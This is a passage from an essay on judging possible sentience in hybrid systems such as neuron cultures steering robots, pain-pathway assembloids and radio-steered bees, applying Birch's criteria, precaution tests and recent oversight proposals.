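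If the right organisation is enough for feeling, an indicator that comes from code could still be evidence of feeling, because the code might be part of whatever feels. But the code would have to be organised in the right way, and the Braille classifier and the Doom decoder are nothing like a global workspace. Both views therefore give little reason to think that the software in these systems feels anything.

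The two sides would disagree sharply about a culture connected to an advanced AI model. Someone who agrees with Seth would worry only about the culture. Someone who thinks organisation is enough might worry more about the model and regard the culture as an accessory. No test of behaviour could settle the matter, because both sides would expect living tissue and a perfect simulation of it to behave identically.

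### An insect under remote control

Electronics can also hide signs of distress in an animal that may well be able to suffer. Birch regards all adult insects as sentience candidates, with or without equipment attached. In 2009 Hirotaka Sato, Michel Maharbiz and colleagues started and stopped a beetle's flight with electrical pulses near its optic lobes, and turned it with pulses to a flight muscle on one side. Other engineers steer cockroaches by stimulating an antenna, which makes the animal turn as if it had touched an obstacle.

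A pulse to the antenna works through the insect's own nervous system, so the insect can still respond in its own way or stop responding, whereas a pulse to a muscle bypasses the brain. If a steered beetle keeps flying towards a source of heat, its flight is no evidence that the heat doesn't bother it, because the equipment may have overridden an attempt to turn away. Similarly, a cockroach can't stop to groom an injured antenna while the equipment is driving its legs. Stimulation can also produce false signs of distress, for instance by making a leg draw up as if the insect were guarding it.

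Investigators should therefore treat a response that is missing under stimulation as untested rather than absent. They could switch off the equipment at intervals, watch what the insect does, and compare it with insects that carry the same equipment but never receive a pulse. They could also record signals from the brain to the muscles, which might reveal an attempt to escape that the pulses had overridden. After the steering has ended, a judgement-bias test like those used on shaken bees could show whether the steering had left the insect more pessimistic.

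An insect steered through a simple radio receiver has two controllers, but only the insect is a candidate for distress. If an advanced AI model did the steering, and if organisation alone is enough for feeling, there could be two candidates sharing one body. One might suffer while the other didn't, and the body's behaviour might reflect only the one in control.

### Counting subjects when tissues are connected

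The number of subjects is less clear when a system contains several pieces of living tissue. In the Braille study, the three organoids never exchanged signals. The classifier just put their 24 spike counts in one list. So there is no reason to treat them as one subject, even though their combined score was higher. If any of them could feel, there would be up to three subjects.

In HIVE, which connects 15 CL1 units, one culture's activity might affect another's, but that alone doesn't merge them. Two people talking on the telephone influence each other and remain two people. The halves of a human brain, which normally belong to one person, exchange far more through a bundle of about 200 million fibres. After surgeons cut this bundle to treat severe epilepsy, each half can respond in some experiments to things the other half hasn't seen, yet the patient behaves much as before in daily life.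 Philosophers still disagree about whether such a patient has one stream of experience or two.

According to integrated information theory, only the system with the highest degree of causal integration among overlapping systems is conscious. If each culture in a network is much more tightly connected within itself than to the others, then there could be up to 15 subjects but no joint one. Most other theories have no rule for deciding which of several overlapping systems is conscious.

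An experiment could at least rule out some possibilities. Researchers could teach one culture that a signal predicts irregular pulses, then see whether the others respond to the signal without having received the pulses. They would need to repeat the test with the cultures disconnected, and again with a program passing on a simple alarm. If the alarm worked just as well, the cultures would be sharing a message rather than a state.

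Engineers can take precautions before they know how many subjects the system contains. If they limit the irregular stimulation that each culture receives, they protect up to 15 separate subjects and probably most of a joint one. These limits would miss only harm that arises from the connections between cultures, such as when two cultures keep disturbing each other. Engineers would have to monitor the whole network to detect that.

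## From indicators to a judgement about a particular system

Birch and colleagues judged octopuses and crabs mainly by counting how many of the eight criteria they met. An ethics committee could do the same for a hybrid system, but it would first have to decide whose abilities to count, and that decision can reverse the result.

### Three systems, scored twice

A flat culture of human neurons directs Cortical Labs' robot dog. Suppose its engineers add an electronic damage sensor and software that weighs damage against reward, holds an injured leg off the ground and records where the injury happened.

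The assembloid arm is an imaginary system in which Pasca's pain-pathway assembloid is connected in a closed loop to a simulated arm. When the arm touches something hot in the simulation, a heater warms the sensory organoid, and a trained decoder turns the cortical organoid's activity into movements. The software also uses simulated camera images and awards points for reaching targets near the heat.

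The steered bee is a bumblebee carrying a radio receiver, which controls its flight with electrical pulses.

In the table, "not applicable" means that the test requires something the system doesn't have, such as a body to tend. The whole-system columns count anything that any part does while the system is running. The other columns count only what the living part does by itself, which for the bee means with the receiver switched off.

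| Criterion | Robot dog, whole | Its culture | Assembloid arm, whole | Its tissue | Steered bee, whole | The bee itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociception | Met | Not met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Sensory integration | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| 3. Integrated nociception | Met | Not applicable | Met | Not met | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4. Analgesia | Not met | Not applicable | Met | Not applicable | Met | Met |
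| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Met | Unknown | Met | Not applicable | Not met | Unknown |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Met | Not applicable | Not met | Not applicable | Not met | Met |
| 7. Associative learning | Met | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Not met | Met |
| 8. Analgesia preference | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not met | Unknown |
| Criteria met | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The robot dog as a whole meets six criteria, but the culture alone is not known to meet any. The dog's damage sensor is electronic, and the culture has no nociceptors and so nothing to connect to a brain region. The controller combines signals from the camera and the joints, but the culture receives only one kind of signal. Lidocaine in the dish would disturb the steering while the software went on guarding the leg, so the whole dog fails the analgesia criterion. The culture alone has no response to injury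 that a drug could change, and no body to guard. The dog's trade-offs and its memory of dangerous places come from code. Whether the culture could make a trade-off is unknown without an experiment like the two-door test. Cultures seem to learn from irregular pulses, but nobody has established that the pulses harm them, so whether they can learn from harm is also unknown.

On the strict reading, the number of criteria the assembloid arm meets falls from six to one. The tissue still meets the nociception criterion but fails the next two, because the software did the integrating. Lidocaine would stop the arm from pulling away, but without the arm the tissue has no behaviour for the drug to alter. The tissue also receives no information about points, so it has nothing to weigh against the heat. The whole system fails the self-protection criterion because the arm never tends the burnt spot, and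 the criterion cannot be applied to the tissue alone because it has no body. The decoder did the learning, and whether the tissue can learn is untested.

The bee meets three criteria while the receiver is steering it and five when the receiver is off. While steered, it can't turn away from a hot feeder, stop to groom a burnt antenna or choose a painkiller, so the whole system fails the last four criteria. With the receiver off, bumblebees groom an antenna that has touched a hot probe and learn to avoid a colour that signals heat. Researchers still dispute the evidence for their trade-offs, and the experiment that offered morphine to honeybees was too weak to settle whether bees seek relief. "Unknown" is a strict grade for the nociceptive pathway, because a bee that learns from heat must be sending the signal to some region that can learn. But true crabs also learn from shocks and were graded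 only "low" on this criterion.

Whole-system scoring would therefore give "strong" evidence of sentience for the robot dog and the assembloid arm, but only "substantial" evidence for the bee. Scoring only the living parts gives "strong" evidence for the bee and puts the other two at the bottom of the scale. The second ranking is far more believable, though it assumes that the software feels nothing. Someone who thinks the right organisation is enough for feeling should score the software too, but separately, because a score that combined its abilities with the culture's would not apply to either.

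### Why counting goes wrong

Criteria that don't apply are hard to score fairly. Counting them as failures penalises tissue for lacking a body, which is weak evidence that it can't feel. Leaving them out and reporting a percentage is no better, because removing tissue can raise the score. The tissue in the assembloid arm meets one of the three criteria with a clear result, or 33%. If someone cut away everything except the sensory organoid, no brain tissue would be left to integrate anything, so a scorer could mark two more criteria as not applicable and give the remaining tissue 100%.

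Indicators that share a cause create a different problem. Suppose we give the robot dog a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, then treat each of its six indicators as tripling the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 729, which raises the probability to about 42%. But the engineers installed all six, and would have done so whether or not the dog could feel. The indicators are therefore no more likely in a sentient dog than in a non-sentient one, so the probability should stay at one in a thousand.

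Birch compares the criteria to symptoms, which make a disease more likely but don't prove it. A doctor also wants to know what caused the symptoms, because even five symptoms are no evidence of the disease if they are all side effects of the same pill.

A better rule would start by assigning each indicator to the part that produces it, using controls such as frozen decoders and recorded responses. It would drop any indicator that someone designed, trained or selected for, and count indicators with a shared mechanism once. It would weight each remaining indicator by how much more common it is in creatures that feel than in negative controls. A missing indicator should lower the probability only if the system had a fair chance to show it. Under this rule, the robot dog has no indicators left, and the assembloid arm has only nociception, which is weak evidence. The bee keeps its wound care and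 its learning, because neither was engineered.

The rule should also allow evidence from outside the list, since the eight criteria are mostly about pain. Birch admits that he might have chosen a less pain-centred list if he had started from scratch. Honeybees in a many-armed maze avoid returning to arms they have already emptied, so they must keep track of where they have been. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that the insect brain's central complex does the same general job as the vertebrate midbrain, modelling the moving body in its surroundings and helping the animal choose what to do next. If feeling depends on that job, the bee is a stronger candidate than its score of five suggests. A culture that showed something similar should also get credit for it, even if it had no nociceptors.

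### Candidate, priority or neither

Even a good rule will rarely give a probability that everyone accepts. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) proposes replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with a choice between three categories that people with different theories can apply.

A system is a sentience candidate, the category used in the brainstem rule, if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility and is detailed enough to design precautions. A system is an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate and people are already affecting it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

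A realistic possibility of sentience can have a probability well below 50%. British government analysts use the phrase for probabilities starting at 40%, which Birch thinks is too high. But he also says there has to be positive evidence. Being unable to rule sentience out is too low a bar for him, because on present knowledge nothing could be ruled out.

The bee is a candidate, as are all adult insects on Birch's account. The flat culture is neither a candidate nor an investigation priority. In Birch's scheme, a system isn't a candidate if there is clear evidence that it lacks a working forebrain, a working midbrain and anything that does the same job, and a layer of cortical cells on a chip lacks all of these. If a culture passed the test of giving something up to get relief, it should become an investigation priority at once.

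The assembloid arm is harder to judge. It has no brainstem, so the brainstem rule doesn't apply. But it connects thalamic and cortical tissue to a source of input and a means of acting, and nobody knows what such tissue would do after months in that closed loop. "Investigation priority" seems the right category, because a few weeks of recording could change the assessment in either direction.

The category "investigation priority" describes the state of the research on an animal, not a partial degree of sentience. Birch puts the group of shrimps that includes the farmed king prawn in this category because hardly anyone has studied them. British law nevertheless recognises them as sentient, along with crabs and lobsters. Birch's team had recommended including them because a law that divided the decapods by suborder would have confused the officials who had to apply it.

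### Choosing a precaution

Birch argues only that it is reckless or negligent to put a candidate at risk without considering which precautions would be proportionate. The answer might be to do nothing. He proposes that a panel of ordinary citizens judge proportionality using four tests. Experts would supply the facts, and the panel would make the value judgements.

Suppose a company wants to steer thousands of bees through collapsed buildings to look for survivors. The panel considers three options: no rules, a ban, or rules that require anaesthesia during surgery, limit the hours of steering and forbid steering bees into hot areas.

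- Permissibility in principle: would the option violate a basic right or go badly against shared values? None of the three obviously does.
- Adequacy: does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if that can't be done, as far as any permissible option can? Having no rules fails if the panel thinks bees may well suffer.
- Reasonable necessity: does it impose costs beyond what adequacy needs? If the package is adequate, the ban fails, especially since the bees might save lives.
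- Consistency: does it fit with how people treat similar risks? The same country probably allows farmers to kill far more insects with pesticides. The panel would have to justify the difference or recommend changing one of the policies.

The panel could reach a different verdict on a bee that a company steers for entertainment. The evidence that the bee is sentient would be the same, but the reason for putting it at risk would be much weaker.

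### If everything alive is conscious

*Walking the Tightrope*, a 2026 commentary on Birch's book by the philosopher Farhan Lakhany, argues that the framework can't both stay neutral and give guidance. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, as a reasonable position. But his criteria exclude plants and single-celled organisms for lacking kinds of evidence that a biopsychist considers irrelevant. If Birch relaxes the criteria to be fair to biopsychism, every living thing becomes a candidate and the framework no longer gives any guidance. If he keeps them, he takes a side in a dispute he meant to stay out of.

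The dilemma arises for hybrid systems such as the CL1. On a biopsychist view, each of its neurons might have its own experiences, and so might the yeast in rising dough.

Birch partly anticipated the objection. He distinguishes between views that people may reasonably hold and views with enough evidence to guide serious decisions. A biopsychist can believe that all life is conscious and still admit that the belief is speculative. Hospitals already rely on this distinction when surgeons remove organs from brain-dead donors, many of whose cells are still alive. Birch says that courts rightly won't hear biopsychist arguments against the practice.

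This defends the policy well but does not show that it is neutral. A committed biopsychist may not accept that biopsychism is more speculative than its rivals, and Lakhany is right that a standard of evidence favours some theories over others. The framework can do without neutrality, since it would still cover a wide range of theories.

Birch could also give a better answer, based on his requirement that the evidence be detailed enough to design precautions. We can't tell from biopsychism whether a neuron prefers 4 pulses per second to 40, or whether yeast minds being baked, so even a committee that accepted it wouldn't know what to change. This is a practical reason to leave single cells out, and it holds even if biopsychism is true.

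### How much evidence a restriction needs

*Neural Organoids*, published in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* in April 2026, argues, by contrast, that people call for precautions too early. Much of its argument concerns the difference between a real chance that an organoid feels pain and a mere possibility that nobody can disprove. The paper holds that restrictions are justified only when there is a non-trivial empirical likelihood that a given type of organoid can have valenced experience. It concludes that present organoids don't reach that threshold and that those of the near to medium term probably won't either.

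Birch also rejects mere possibility as a standard, and in 2024 he didn't regard existing organoids as candidates. He disagrees about what would count as a real chance. In *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning (2021) propose taking precautions as soon as an organoid contains structures that are sufficient for experience in humans according to any one serious theory. They accept Merker's midbrain theory as one such theory, though they describe the evidence for it as fairly weak. *Neural Organoids* would reserve strong measures for warning signs that fit the predictions of more than one theory.

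Requiring agreement between theories would reduce false alarms, but it could also delay action for a long time. Some theories locate feeling in the cortex and others in the midbrain, so a midbrain organoid might fully meet one theory's criteria and never meet another's. Birch and Browning's standard risks false alarms instead. They mention organoids with a discernible midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate (a temporary layer under the developing cortex). Pasca's assembloid includes a thalamic organoid, so it might already qualify, although Birch's later brainstem rule wouldn't cover it.

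The two sides also differ on timing. Birch and Browning want governments to prepare the rules before anyone needs them, because law changes more slowly than laboratory research. For artificial systems, Birch goes further and argues that regulation should run ahead of the risks from current technology. This is compatible with the Cambridge paper's estimate of today's risk, because a government can write a rule now that has no effect until an organoid meets its conditions.

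The paper's case is also weaker for hybrid systems than for organoids alone. It points out that cortical organoids have no behaviour to compare with an animal's, but engineers provide some when they add a robot. Although the robot isn't evidence of feeling, it allows tests that can't be run on an isolated organoid.

### Two ways to be wrong

Birch begins his book with Kate Bainbridge, who caught a brain infection at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers assumed she was unconscious and explained nothing to her. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she described having fluid suctioned through her mouth and said she had "tried to hold my breath to get away from all the pain".

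Bainbridge had a human brain and had been conscious all her life, so the chance that she could feel was always far higher than for any dish of cells. Her case shows how much harm can result from missing a sufferer, but not how often this happens. It also shows that the mistake can last because the sufferer can't report it. A neural culture would never get a keyboard to report its suffering with, and a company that made this mistake with one unit would repeat it in every unit it sold.

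Treating a system as capable of distress when it is not can also cause harm. Birch warns that excessive caution about organoids could undermine their use as a replacement for animals. If the rules for an assembloid were much stricter than those for a mouse, some laboratories would go back to using mice, which almost certainly suffer. Patients could also wait longer for treatments. Birch and Browning reply that people make the same objection to regulating animal research, where few find it persuasive, and that regulation lets researchers argue that the benefits justify the harm. Their reply addresses the fear of a ban, but paperwork and delay would still do some harm.

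A simple calculation shows why the choice of precaution matters as much as the probability. A precaution is worth taking if

p × e × S > C

where *p* is the chance that the system can suffer, *e* is the share of the suffering that the precaution would prevent, *S* is the amount of suffering if the system can suffer, and *C* is the cost. Suppose *S* is 1,000. A limit on irregular stimulation costs 2 and prevents half the suffering, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.4%. A ban costs 300 and prevents all of it, so compared with doing nothing it is worthwhile above 30%. Once the limit is in place, a ban would prevent only the remaining 500 for a further 298, and *p* would have to be about 60%. A committee that put the probability at 1% should adopt the limit and reject the ban.

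The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure *S* for a culture. Birch would let a panel see such calculations but not be bound by them, because they contain hidden value judgements. Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties of precaution*, thinks the framework needs a more specific justification, area by area, for giving priority to not overlooking beings that suffer. He also wants it to distinguish between kinds of risk aversion, since they can lead to different policies. For example, someone who most fears causing agony would restrict the assembloid arm on thin evidence, while someone who most fears giving up a pain treatment for nothing would wait for stronger evidence.

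How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the purpose of the system. Pasca's assembloid could help people in chronic pain, and the main alternatives include experiments on animals. A robot dog doesn't need living tissue to walk to a target, because an ordinary computer can control it. Restricting the dog would therefore require less evidence, even if the two kinds of tissue were equally likely to feel.

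### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist, worked on international stem cell guidelines about five years ago. He told NPR that his group had a "wait and see attitude" to organoids at the time. In November 2025 he joined about 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering 50 years earlier.

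The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) describes gaps in the oversight of this research. In the United States, one kind of committee protects human research subjects, another protects laboratory animals, and some institutions have a third for stem cells. Each reviews proposals one at a time, so none monitors the field as a whole. The international stem cell guidelines have had three substantial revisions in 18 years. The conference participants agreed that the field needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public and guidance that anticipates problems, but they didn't choose an organisation to do the work.

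Some researchers have proposed review triggers, which are combinations of size, complexity and function that would require an ethical review. This is promising if the triggers depend mainly on function. A trigger based on neuron count would flag large, disorganised organoids and miss a small one with a working midbrain. For a hybrid system, a useful trigger would be evidence that the tissue itself avoids a signal, after controls have ruled out the software as the cause.

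Animal-research law is the most developed model for what a review should involve. A British act of 1986 requires scientists to have a licence for procedures that could hurt a protected animal. They must show that the benefits justify the harm and that they have tried to replace animals, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering. Birch and Browning would bring organoids with warning signs of sentience under the same act. Birch would like the same boards to review animal and organoid research so the boards can compare them, though he thinks a new law might be easier to pass than an amendment. He also considers a temporary or permanent ban on particular types of organoid an option, provided it does not restrict safer research.

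The model fits hybrid systems imperfectly. British scientists need a licence if a procedure could cause as much pain as a hypodermic injection, and nobody can say which pattern of pulses would be equivalent for a culture. The act protects vertebrates and cephalopods, so it doesn't cover the steered bee, the only clear candidate of the three systems. Mice with human grafts are covered, but Lavazza thinks their oversight committees should have the power to pause a study if the usual signs of distress become unreliable. He would also count the harm of producing the animals, which in the September experiment included killing most of the littermates that had an intact cortex.

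Stem cell committees could do some of this work. A researcher quoted by The Transmitter points out that some of these committees already review all neural organoid research at their institutions. But Montojo (2026), in *From Principles to Practice*, asks when a study needs expertise beyond a committee's usual scope, and hybrid systems will often need it. A stem cell biologist may not know how to check whether a decoder has learned the task by itself.

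A company's rack of CL1s in a data centre may not be part of any research project that a university committee would see. Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate* describes an article in *Nature* that recommends independent oversight committees specifically for biocomputing. Its main concern is that people who donated cells for medical research never agreed to those cells becoming part of a computer, but the committees would also review the ethics of each project. Birch proposes licences for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate. A licensed company would have to follow a code of practice, and help pay for writing one if none existed.

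On 29 October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced a group that will write best-practice guidance for Britain (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*). Its members include the regulators of animal research and human tissue. The group will consider organoids combined with computational technologies, and will probably try to agree on what "sentience" means for these systems. The guidance won't have the force of law, and it won't apply in Melbourne or Singapore, where Cortical Labs plans its largest installations.
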